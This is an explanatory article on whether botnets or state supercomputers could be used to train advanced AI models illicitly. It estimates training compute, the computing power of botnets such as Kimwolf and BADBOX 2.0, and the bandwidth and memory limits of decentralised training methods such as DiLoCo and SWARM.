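# Could botnets or government computers be used to train advanced AI models illicitly?

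## What would it mean to train an AI model without a data centre of one's own?

Training is the process by which an AI model acquires its abilities. A computer passes a very large number of examples through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it so that its outputs improve. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the companies that develop these models keep the chips in purpose-built data centres. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, puts the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about $35 billion. Training a single model costs less, but the most advanced ones still cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

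Someone without that money, or with a reason to stay out of sight, might try to use computers that already exist. Criminals run botnets, which are large networks of home and office devices that they control over the internet without the owners' consent. States run supercomputers for science and data centres for defence and intelligence. Whether either could produce an advanced model depends on how much computation training takes and how engineers have to organise it.

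### What a training run does

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of sums and multiplications whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train a language model, engineers first cut a huge body of text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. The computer takes a batch of this text, uses the model to predict each next token, and measures the error. It then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the error. It makes those changes and repeats the process with the next batch. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that this took about 235,000 rounds of adjustment.

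No single chip could do this in a reasonable time, or even hold a model of that size in its memory, so engineers divide the work. They can give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a share of every batch, or split the model itself so that different chips handle different layers. Either way, the chips have to exchange results constantly. If each group has its own copy, the groups must combine their gradients before the next round can start, and a gradient contains one number for every parameter in the model. Chips that finish early sit idle until the exchange is done. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give this communication overhead as the reason developers concentrate their chips in large data centres.

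An AI model doesn't have to be trained in a single building. Google split the training of its Gemini 2.5 model across several neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested a run between two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. The same article works out a much larger hypothetical run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. It would need 4,800 km of dedicated fibre carrying 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, about thirty times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. This network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. A company that owns the sites can pay for such links, but someone using other people's machines is limited to the connections those machines already have.

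### How much computing a model takes

Two numbers are enough for a fair estimate of the work in a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Compute is computing power used for AI. Total compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. Running the token forwards through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which produces the gradient, takes twice as many, adding four.

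For example, the company Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. Training therefore took 6 × (7.27×10^10) × (1.1×10^12), or about 4.8×10^23 FLOP.

The length of a training run depends on the total computation and the rate at which the hardware performs it. Analysts usually express the size of machines in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of AI) with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second when it stores each number in 16 bits. Real training achieves only about a third of that peak, a rate called the effective throughput. At that rate, one H100 would take about 46 years to perform the computation used to train Covenant-72B. A thousand would take 17 days if the links between them were fast enough.

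For models like DeepSeek-V3, which use only part of the network to process each token, the rule should count only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which puts its training compute at 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give an answer eighteen times too high.

It also covers only part of the compute needed to develop a model, because Epoch AI's "training compute" counts the final run but not the experiments before it. Those experiments can use a lot of compute. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. An illicit developer could save much of this compute by copying a published recipe, but would probably still need some trial runs, since nobody has published a recipe for a network of hijacked machines.

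### What counts as "advanced"

It makes sense to define "advanced" by training compute, because that is what a botnet or a government computer would have to supply. Compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, however. Training methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a better model each year, and Sastry and colleagues point out that specialised systems have shown impressive abilities with far less compute than the leading general ones. It is useful to distinguish three levels of compute.

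The lowest is about 10^23 FLOP, which is the level of Covenant-72B. Models trained with this much compute are no longer rare. By 2024, Epoch AI had counted 81 above this threshold, almost half of them with weights that anyone could download, and it cautions that the number of published models at this level could easily be four times its projections.

The middle level runs from 10^24 to a little over 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 is in the lower half of this range. OpenAI's GPT-4 is at the top, with an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP, and was the first model to pass 10^25. It was the best model available in 2023, and Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models at 10^25 FLOP or more. Some legal thresholds for AI regulation fall in or near this range.

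The highest level is the largest run for which a public estimate exists. Epoch AI's largest estimate is about 5×10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a higher New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The two figures differ by a factor of two, which is within the uncertainty of such estimates. Even those that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three, and its "speculative" ones by a factor of thirty. The top level is therefore best read as 5×10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. It is also rising, because the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a developer who took two years over a run would be 25 times further behind the leaders at the end than at the start.

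Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, an example of what the leading AI developers have, held the record for computing capacity in October 2025, with about 370,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's article on internet training puts the site's effective throughput at about 3×10^20 FLOP per second, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than 16-bit. The following times are the training totals divided by that rate and, separately, by the rate of a thousand H100s running at a third of their 16-bit peak.

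| Training compute | Example | 1,000 H100s | Fairwater Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | lowest level | 3.5 days | 6 minutes |
| 3.3×10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 | 115 days | 3 hours |
| 2.1×10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 years | 19 hours |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | Grok 4 (estimate) | 48 years | 19 days |

These are idealised figures for a whole site working on one job, and companies don't normally run their sites that way. Still, they roughly agree with *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), which assumed 16-bit arithmetic and found that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or one every 31 hours. GPT-4 itself took 90 to 100 days to train.

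Larger sites have opened since, and the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. New Carlisle was the largest site by power capacity operating in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its computing hardware alone can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Analysts build these estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expect most to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the most computing capacity, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists it as the world's largest AI data centre.

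### Three meanings of "illicit"

The simplest case is theft, in which a criminal takes over other people's machines and trains a model on them. The machines might be a botnet of many thousands of household devices, or a few racks of accelerators inside one company. The intrusion is a crime whatever the machines compute, and the owners will want to stop it as soon as they notice.

In the diversion of public machines, an employee with a valid login, or an intruder with a stolen one, runs a training job on a state-owned computer. The public paid for that computer to do something else, such as weather forecasting, so the state is the victim even though it owns the hardware.

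A state may also train a model itself, in secret or in breach of a law or treaty. Nothing is stolen in this case, and it is the easiest to misjudge because a government's use of its own computers is ordinarily lawful. A research ministry that trains a language model on a national supercomputer is doing normal public science. An intelligence agency that trains one on classified machines is working in secret, as agencies routinely and lawfully do. Such a run is illegal only if it breaks a rule that binds the state, whether or not it is secret.

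### Where the question comes from

Interest in such scenarios comes from a debate about how to govern AI. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that most writing on AI and society treated computing power only as the trigger for recent progress. Hwang argued that hardware also affects who controls the technology. Chips are physical goods that reach users through a complicated international supply chain, which governments already influence through industrial and trade policy. Governments might therefore be able to govern AI through its hardware.

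Six years later Sastry and colleagues, who credit Hwang as among the first to see this, developed the idea into a full argument. They observe that data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because they are easy to copy and share. Chips are tangible, and they have four properties that help a regulator. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that uses a lot of power. Suppliers can refuse chips to a particular buyer. Officials can measure computing power and verify reports of it. Finally, a few firms dominate several of the key steps in making the chips. Possible measures include an international register of AI chips and a requirement that cloud providers report large training runs.

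All four properties weaken when the computer is a botnet. The devices sit in thousands of separate homes and offices, so there is no big data centre to find. Refusing to sell chips doesn't stop a botnet from using devices that lawful buyers already own, and those owners can't report a computation they don't know about. The supply chain that Sastry and colleagues describe is for "AI chips", by which they mean high-end data-centre parts that household devices do not contain. They also advise governments to leave small-scale computing out of regulation, partly to protect privacy, and they list evasion among the weaknesses of the whole approach. Epoch AI says that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that training over the internet will stay far behind training in large data centres.

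A government computer poses nearly the opposite problem. It is large, sits at a known address, and has chips that somebody keeps an inventory of. But it has a legitimate reason to exist and to use a lot of power, so observers can infer little from its presence about what it is computing. The state that owns it may also be responsible for inspecting such computers.

A botnet has very many machines, but most are weak, they are joined by slow links, and they drop out whenever their owners switch them off. A government has far fewer machines, which are powerful and well connected, but they were often designed for other kinds of calculation, and other users have usually claimed the time on them. Adding up the machines' peak FLOP per second could therefore overstate how useful either route would be for training.

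## How much computing power does a botnet hold?

Recent botnets consist mostly of cheap household electronics such as television boxes, routers and security cameras. Each device has a small processor designed for one simple task. A botnet's computing power depends on how many devices it has and how fast each one calculates, and both numbers are uncertain.

### What recent botnets contain

On 2 January 2026, Krebs on Security (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, reported that a botnet called Kimwolf had infected more than 2 million devices. The count came from Synthient, a company that tracks such networks. Two-thirds of the devices were Android TV boxes, small units costing $40 to $400 that stream video to a television. Kimwolf also spread to digital photo frames. Its operators sold attacks that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. They also rented out the infected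 devices as residential proxies, which relay a stranger's internet traffic so it seems to come from the device owner's home.

Kimwolf grew out of an older botnet, Aisuru, which had spread to at least 700,000 routers, cameras and similar devices by late October 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2025). In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted both, along with two smaller rivals, JackSkid and Mossad. The four botnets together included more than 3 million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

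The most recent large case is XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes that Google and its partners dismantled, as Google announced on 2 November 2026. Google concluded that the boxes' Chinese manufacturer had supplied the malicious software. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that investigators found the same software in karaoke machines, digital signs and telehealth devices. Google expected the operation to cut off access to at least 10 million more infected devices. By then Kimwolf had broken into much smaller pieces, because dozens of proxy companies had fixed the weakness that let it spread.

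The biggest single count is for BADBOX 2.0, which had compromised over 10 million Android devices by July 2025. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) called it the largest known botnet of internet-connected TVs.

Botnets linked to states are much smaller, because spies use them to disguise where their traffic comes from and don't need millions of devices for that. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partners from nine other countries, describes Raptor Train, a network managed by a Chinese company. In 2024 it had infected more than 200,000 devices, including routers, cameras, video recorders and office storage units. A smaller network, JDY, searches the internet for vulnerable equipment, much of it on American military networks. Black Lotus Labs, the threat research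 team of the network operator Lumen, counted about 650 devices in JDY in January 2024 and had found more than 1,500 by June 2026 (Constantin, *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers*, 2026). The JDY software that Black Lotus Labs obtained runs only on MIPS processors, which are common in routers and other embedded equipment.

### Why the counts are uncertain

Researchers usually see a botnet as a list of internet addresses, and one device can appear under many of them because home internet providers often change their customers' addresses. In 2009 a research team took control of Torpig, a botnet of PCs, for ten days and could tell the machines apart. It counted about 180,000 infected PCs, which had connected from 1.2 million addresses. Counting addresses instead would have overestimated the botnet's size "by an order of magnitude", the researchers warned in The Register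 (2009). Similarly, XLab, a Chinese security firm, saw 2.7 million addresses in the Kimwolf botnet but estimated that it had at least 1.8 million devices. Not all of these were online at once, because people switch their TV boxes off at night and live in different time zones.

Estimates can also differ a great deal within weeks. Krebs on Security (2025) estimated on 10 October 2025 that Aisuru had 300,000 hosts, less than half the figure it published 18 days later. Adding botnets together also risks counting the same devices twice. After Synthient exposed how Kimwolf spread, several new botnets copied the method and competed for the same vulnerable devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

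Estimates of a single botnet's size can differ widely. Authorities disrupted Sality, a botnet of Windows PCs, on 31 August 2026. Investigators linked more than 11 million addresses to it over its 23 years, and Europol put its peak at up to one million infected machines, but CircleID cautions that both figures describe its history. Only the number of machines still infected at the time of the disruption would matter to someone who wanted to train a model. *Peer Pressure* (2026), from CrowdStrike, the security company that carried out the technical part of the operation, puts that number at just over 15,000.

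### The computing power of two million TV boxes

A reasonable assumption for the chip in a cheap TV box is 3×10^10 FLOP per second. Such a chip might have four processor cores running at 1 to 2 billion cycles per second, with each core completing four to eight operations per cycle. This gives a peak of between 1.6×10^10 and 6.4×10^10, and the assumed figure lies near the middle. Applying it to all of Kimwolf's devices, including those that aren't TV boxes, gives

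2,000,000 × (3×10^10) = 6×10^16 FLOP per second,

which is the peak rate of about 60 H100s. One H100 is worth roughly 33,000 TV boxes.

The same assumption gives a rough figure for the other botnets. The figure is probably too high for botnets made of routers and cameras, which don't need as fast a processor as a device that plays video.

| Botnet | Date of count | Devices | Peak rate in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
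| BADBOX 2.0 | July 2025 | over 10 million | 300 |
| Kimwolf | January 2026 | over 2 million | 60 |
| XCPE | November 2026 | over 1.3 million | 40 |
| Aisuru | October 2025 | at least 700,000 | 20 |
| Raptor Train | 2024 | over 200,000 | 6 |
| JDY | June 2026 | over 1,500 | 0.05 |

The assumed chip speed could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but only a far larger error would change the conclusion. Even if every box were ten times faster than assumed, Kimwolf would match 600 H100s, about a six-hundredth of the capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site.

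If the boxes could exchange data without delay or overhead, and if they did useful work at a third of their peak rate, as in a data centre, Kimwolf would sustain 2×10^16 FLOP per second. It would take 58 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, the lowest of the three levels of training compute. Matching the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 would take about five years, and matching GPT-4's would take about 33 years. These estimates also assume that two million owners leave their boxes on day and night.

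### A hypothetical botnet of gaming PCs

Graphics cards provide much more computing power per machine, because the arithmetic that draws a game's images is similar to that of a neural network. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card from 2021, has 3,584 processing cores that run at up to 1.78 billion cycles per second and complete two operations per cycle, for a total of 1.3×10^13 FLOP per second. The card also has special units for multiplying matrices, which roughly double the rate for the 16-bit arithmetic used in training, to about 2.5×10^13. At that peak rate, one card is equivalent to a fortieth of an H100 or about 800 TV boxes.

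A botnet of 100,000 PCs with this card would have a combined peak of 2.5×10^18 FLOP per second, equal to 2,500 H100s. But the criminals would not have the cards all the time. Suppose that each PC is on for eight hours a day and that its owner is using the card for half of that. The botnet then gets four hours a day from each card, a sixth of the total. If training again achieves a third of the peak rate during those hours, the average is

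(2.5×10^18) × 1/6 × 1/3 ≈ 1.4×10^17 FLOP per second.

That is still seven times what Kimwolf could sustain with twenty times as many devices. The times below assume, as before, that communication takes no time. The last column instead assumes every card is available day and night, which is the best case for the attacker.

| Training compute | Example | Kimwolf, always on | Gaming PCs, 4 hours a day | Gaming PCs, always on |
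|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | lowest level | 58 days | 8 days | 1.4 days |
| 3.3×10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 | 5 years | 9 months | 46 days |
| 2.1×10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (estimate) | 33 years | 5 years | 10 months |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | Grok 4 (estimate) | 790 years | 110 years | 19 years |

Based on computing power alone, a large botnet of gaming PCs could reach the lowest level in days and the lower part of the middle level within a year. It could not reach the highest level even if every card ran around the clock. Home connections are slow and gaming cards have little memory, so the real times would be much longer.

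None of the botnets described above resembles this one. Criminals have controlled 100,000 PCs at once, as Torpig and Sality show, but many PCs have no separate graphics card, and office machines rarely need one. If one infected PC in ten had a card as good as the RTX 3060, the operator would need a million infected PCs to collect 100,000 cards, as many PCs as Sality had at its peak. On the same assumption, the 15,000 PCs left in Sality in August 2026 would contain 1,500 such cards, with a combined peak of nearly 40 H100s. That is about the same as the estimate for XCPE, which had more than eighty times as many devices.

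### What volunteers achieved with Folding@home

A volunteer network has reached this much computing power. Folding@home uses people's spare computing time to simulate how proteins move, which helps researchers look for new drugs. Epoch AI treats it as the largest collaborative computing project to date. At its peak it reached 2.43×10^18 FLOP per second, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers of the time combined. That is about 40 times the estimated peak of Kimwolf and almost exactly the same as the 100,000 gaming PCs.

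Epoch AI calculates that a network running at this rate for 100 days would perform about 2×10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. This calculation treats all of the computation as useful for training. If only a third of it were useful, as in the estimates above, the same run would take 300 days, and the network would have to stay at its record peak throughout.

Volunteers who donate computing time to science got far ahead of criminals who control millions of devices, largely because of graphics cards. At 2.5×10^13 FLOP per second each, 2,400 cards match the computing power of the whole Kimwolf botnet. Volunteers can offer their fastest machine and leave it running overnight, while a botnet operator gets whatever is insecure. The devices that are easiest to keep control of also tend to be weak. Black Lotus Labs notes that routers and similar equipment have little monitoring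 or security software.

Botnet operators have also had little reason to look for fast processors. A proxy service needs a home internet address and some spare bandwidth, and a flooding attack needs many connections sending traffic at once. A $40 TV box can do either job. Aisuru could produce nearly 30 terabits of traffic per second, enough for one of the largest attacks recorded, with devices whose combined computing power would match perhaps 20 H100s. An operator who decided to train a model would therefore have to build a different kind of botnet first, and the fast machines in it would have other profitable uses.

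Comparing a botnet to Folding@home also overstates how useful the botnet would be for training. Folding@home volunteers' machines could work on separate simulations and send back the results when they finished, while machines training a model would lose time exchanging gradients.

### The claim that botnets out-compute supercomputers

The idea that criminals own the world's most powerful computer dates from 2007, when it was applied to Storm, a botnet of Windows PCs. On 31 August, Gutmann (2007) claimed in *World's most powerful supercomputer goes online*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that Storm "easily outperforms" BlueGene/L, then the top-ranked supercomputer. He compared their hardware. Storm had 1 to 10 million processors, depending on the estimate, while BlueGene/L had 128,000 processor cores. At a gigabyte per PC, Storm had 1 to 10 petabytes of memory, compared with BlueGene/L's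 32 terabytes. Gutmann based his typical infected PC on a survey of people who used Valve's gaming service, whose machines were probably better than average.

A week later, *Storm Worm Botnet More Powerful Than Top Supercomputers* (Gaudin, 2007) repeated the claim in the trade press. Matt Sergeant of the security company MessageLabs told Gaudin that 2 million of Storm's machines would outperform the top 500 supercomputers combined, and he suspected that the botnet might have as many as 50 million. Adam Swidler of Postini, another security firm, estimated 1 to 2 million machines but still thought Storm had more capacity than BlueGene in "pure theoretical throughput". Gaudin added that nobody could give a detailed comparison, because nobody knew how many machines Storm had or how powerful each one was. Bitdefender later made the same general claim about medium and large botnets, comparing them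 with BlueGene/P, a successor with a peak of 3×10^15 FLOP per second.

The claim was plausible for theoretical peak rates. Gutmann's typical PC ran at about 2.8 billion cycles per second. If it completed two operations per cycle, a million of them would total 5.6×10^15 FLOP per second, nearly twice the peak of BlueGene/P. Reaching that total would require a million real machines, all on at the same time, and the later experience with Torpig gives reason to doubt early counts.

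Within hours, people on the mailing lists raised the objection that matters more for AI, about communication between a botnet's computers. The world ranking of supercomputers uses a test called LINPACK, in which a machine solves a very large system of linear equations and its processors have to exchange intermediate results as they work. Kletnieks (2007), in *World's most powerful supercomputer goes online*, replied that Storm would probably do poorly on this test because a job split across a million nodes needs some communication between them, preferably fast. Weimer (2007), under the same title, thought it unfair to compare a botnet with a tightly connected machine at all, and suggested comparing it with a grid, a loose collection of computers that share out work.

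Gutmann agreed the same day that a botnet's LINPACK score would probably be "nowhere near" that of a purpose-built supercomputer, but explained that the original point was about the quantity of hardware, and that botnet operators had no use for linear algebra anyway. That was a fair defence in 2007, when operators wanted to send spam, but it doesn't apply to training a neural network, which consists largely of linear algebra and also needs frequent communication between machines.

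Today the claim is false even for theoretical peak performance. In 2007 an infected PC had a processor similar to those in many supercomputers, so counting processors gave at least a rough idea of the relative power of botnets and supercomputers. Since then the largest botnets have moved from PCs to TV boxes, and supercomputers have moved to accelerators. In 2022 the fastest supercomputer passed 10^18 FLOP per second, more than sixteen times Kimwolf's estimated peak, and it did so in 64-bit arithmetic, which is more demanding than the 16-bit kind used for AI.

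The number of devices in a botnet is now a poor measure of its computing power, because one device can be tens of thousands of times as powerful as another. By the estimate above, Storm's first million PCs would have had a combined peak rate of about six H100s. AI companies buy thousands of servers that each hold eight H100s, and a criminal who broke into one of them would gain more raw computing power than all 200,000 devices in Raptor Train could supply.

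## Why is it hard to train a large model over home internet connections?

The botnet training times above assume that the machines exchange data instantly. Home connections are so slow that, with the ordinary training method, the machines would spend almost all their time sending data to one another. Most of the machines also have far too little memory to hold a large model. Researchers have found partial remedies for both problems, but each has drawbacks, and some make the other problem worse.

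### How machines normally share the work

Engineers call the simplest way to train one model on many machines data parallelism. Each participating machine, or node, starts with an identical copy of the model. Every update then takes four steps:

1. Each node takes a different share of the next batch of text.
2. It runs that share through its copy of the model and calculates a gradient.
3. The nodes send one another their gradients and average them.
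4. Every node makes the same change to its copy, so the copies stay identical.

The third step, averaging the gradients, is the slow part because every node has to wait for it to finish. Nodes usually average by passing pieces of the gradient around a ring, once to add them up and once to hand out the totals. Each node therefore moves about twice as much data as the gradient contains, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training over the internet. This amount hardly depends on the number of nodes. Adding machines speeds up the second step, because each has less text to process, but not the third.

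Data centres can handle the traffic that training creates because their links are extremely fast. Accelerators inside one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate servers exchange tens of gigabytes per second. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) per second as a typical home upload speed, which is more than a thousand times slower than either. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis, the company that built Agora, says internet links in general are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in data centres.

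### 5,000 years of communication

Epoch AI works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3 and its 235,000 updates. If the nodes store each number in the gradient in 32 bits, the time for one exchange is

2 × (671 billion parameters) × (32 bits) ÷ (60 million bits per second) ≈ 8 days.

Repeating that 235,000 times takes about 5,000 years.

The hypothetical botnet of 100,000 gaming PCs, with every graphics card always on, could do the arithmetic for one update in about 17 seconds, but it would then wait 8 days for the exchange to finish. Faster graphics cards would barely help, since they could only shorten the 17 seconds.

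By the same calculation, home connections could handle a model of at most about 600 million parameters in this way if an exchange may take no more than ten minutes. That is less than a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

### The memory limit

Data parallelism also requires every node to hold the whole model, along with the working numbers that training adds. Most developers use an optimiser called Adam, a rule for turning gradients into changes, which keeps two running averages for every parameter. One tracks recent gradients and the other tracks their squares. At 4 bytes per number, each parameter needs 4 bytes for itself, 4 for its gradient and 8 for Adam's averages, or 16 in total. For DeepSeek-V3 this comes to

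(671 billion) × (16 bytes) ≈ 10.7 terabytes.

Using only some of its parameters for each token saves DeepSeek-V3 computation but no memory, because different tokens use different parameters.

A cheap TV box has about 2 gigabytes of memory, and gaming graphics cards have 8 to 24. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 24-gigabyte card could train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the TV box could train one of at most 125 million. The real limits are lower because training must also store intermediate results.

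A node can keep some of these numbers in the computer's main memory instead. Avraham and colleagues did this with the optimiser's numbers and required contributors to have at least 80 gigabytes of main memory, which few home PCs have. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) tried a similar technique on just four layers of the size used in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It needed 190 gigabytes at its peak.

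Companies with data centres solve the memory problem by dividing every layer among many chips. The chips then have to exchange data at each layer, not just once per update. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) gives this as the central reason large training runs need links approaching a terabyte per second. Dividing layers this way over home connections would make the communication problem much worse.

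### Exchanging updates less often

The most obvious way to save communication is to do more work between exchanges. In local SGD, each node makes many updates to its own copy before the nodes average their results. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the basic procedure of adjusting a model one batch at a time.)

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapted this idea to language models. Every node starts from the same parameters and trains alone for 500 steps on its own share of the data. It then subtracts its final parameters from the starting ones, and the difference summarizes what it learned. The nodes average these differences and treat the result as one large gradient. They use it to update the starting parameters with momentum, which means that each update also includes part of the previous ones. All nodes then train for another 500 steps from the new parameters.

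This cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of 500, with surprisingly little effect on model quality in the experiments. Eight nodes trained a 150-million-parameter model to a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same data and compute. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Both runs continued from a partly trained model, but starting from scratch raised perplexity by only about 0.1.

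The copies drift apart while they train alone, and an average of very different copies is a poor guide to how the model should change. When Douillard and colleagues averaged the copies every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by 2.9%, which is still a small loss for communicating one-twentieth as often. Adding nodes worked less well. Going from 8 nodes to 64 used eight times the compute but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use 100,000 machines. The largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters.

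DiLoCo also needs more memory than ordinary training. Each node has to keep the starting parameters and the momentum, which adds 8 bytes per parameter, or 5.4 terabytes for DeepSeek-V3. The nodes exchange data less often, but each exchange is as large as in ordinary training. Over a 60-megabit link, they would train for a little over two hours and then spend 8 days communicating.

### Sending smaller updates

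Nodes can also shrink each exchange by sending numbers at lower precision, which is called quantisation. Going from 32 bits to 4 makes a message eight times smaller. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) used one bit for each number's sign and three for its approximate size. The nodes still calculated their gradients and added up the messages in 32 bits. The researchers found no sign of worse results, even for a model with a billion parameters. Others have tried a single bit per number, but Epoch AI notes that nobody has yet shown this to work at scale.

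A node can also leave out most of the numbers, which is called sparsification. It sends only the largest changes, or a random selection, and the others treat the rest as zero. Sending the largest changes saves somewhat less data than it seems to, because the node also has to specify which parameters they belong to. On a 500-million-parameter model, Douillard and colleagues found that dropping values did significantly worse than rounding them, especially when they chose the values at random.

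Part of the problem is that a small change which always points the same way may never be large enough to send. Error feedback corrects for this by having each node save whatever it didn't send and add it to the next gradient:

new leftover = (old leftover + gradient) − (what the node sent).

Suppose that a node sends only changes of at least 1, and that the gradient for one parameter is 0.3 every time. Without error feedback, the node would never send it. With error feedback, the node keeps a running total of the unsent amounts, which grows to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.2, and sends it in the fourth round. The first gradient therefore arrives three rounds late, after the rest of the model has changed. Storing the unsent amounts also takes up memory, one number for every parameter.

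Researchers often combine these methods. According to Epoch AI, CocktailSGD used both quantisation and sparsification to fine-tune models of up to 20 billion parameters. SparseLoCo combines both with DiLoCo's local steps, and Covenant AI used it to train Covenant-72B.

### Computing while the data travels

Even a small exchange wastes time if the nodes stop training until it finishes. In Streaming DiLoCo, a method from Douillard and colleagues, each node divides the model into fragments of three layers and sends them at different times, so that it never has to transmit everything at once. The node keeps training while a fragment is in transit, then blends the averaged version it receives with its own newer values.

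The Streaming DiLoCo paper estimates training times for a model with a billion parameters and 25 billion tokens of text. With unlimited bandwidth, training would take 0.67 hours. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, it would take 109 hours with ordinary data parallelism and 0.88 hours with Streaming DiLoCo, which would cut the total data sent from 441 terabytes to 1.1. The finished models were about equally good. However, these experiments used only two copies of the model, each on its own group of closely connected chips.

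With this method, a node always blends in an average that is slightly out of date. A delay of up to ten steps raised the model's error by less than 0.2%, but the researchers advise a limit of five because longer delays saved little extra time.

That limit makes overlapping much less useful over a home connection. Five steps on the gaming-PC botnet would last about 85 seconds, while sending all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would take about a day even at 4 bits each. Sending the model in fragments doesn't close a gap that large. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) likewise found that overlapping saved negligible time compared with plain DiLoCo at low bandwidth. It also found that with a five-step delay and no division into fragments, training broke down within about 900 steps. Overlapping may therefore depend on the fragments for its stability.

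For a simulated model of 100 billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues found that their best method needed a link of between 1 and 5 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, compared with 300 gigabits per second for ordinary data parallelism. This is a large improvement for a company with several data centres, but a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second is about 17 times too slow even for the lower figure.

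### Splitting the model across nodes

None of these methods solves the memory problem, because every node still holds a full copy of the model. The alternative, pipeline parallelism, gives each node only a few layers, so it needs memory only for those. The first node runs a passage of text through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the node with the next layers. Gradients later travel back along the same route.

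In a fixed chain of home computers, one slow machine would hold up all the others. In SWARM, Ryabinin and colleagues instead assign a group of interchangeable machines to each set of layers. Software picks a route through the groups for every small batch, sends more work to faster machines, and avoids any that stop responding. Machines can also move to a group that has fallen behind.

When a model is split in this way, larger models need less bandwidth relative to their computation. The activations for each token are a list of numbers as long as the model is wide. Each layer multiplies that list by matrices whose height and width both grow with the model. Doubling the model's width therefore doubles the data that a node has to send but quadruples its computation, so the node needs only half the bandwidth for the same amount of computing. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law.

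The tests used Nvidia V100 accelerators on links of 500 megabits per second. The table shows the share of time the chips spent computing for three model sizes. The smallest is the size of BERT, an early Google language model, and the largest has layers as wide as GPT-3's. The rows show the effect of latency, the time between sending data to another node and getting a reply.

| Added latency | BERT size | 4,096 numbers per token | GPT-3 width |
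|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 32% | 82% |
| 100 milliseconds | 3% | 15% | 60% |
| 200 milliseconds | 2% | 10% | 49% |

A delay of 100 milliseconds is roughly what there would be between nodes on different continents. The results for the widest model are impressive, but these links were eight times faster than a 60-megabit upload. A newer chip would also finish its computation sooner and spend a larger share of its time waiting.

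Activations are still large. In the 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham and colleagues trained, the activations for a 4,096-token passage contained 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 megabits in total. Sending them from one group of layers to the next would take more than 3 seconds at 200 megabits per second and 11 seconds at 60.

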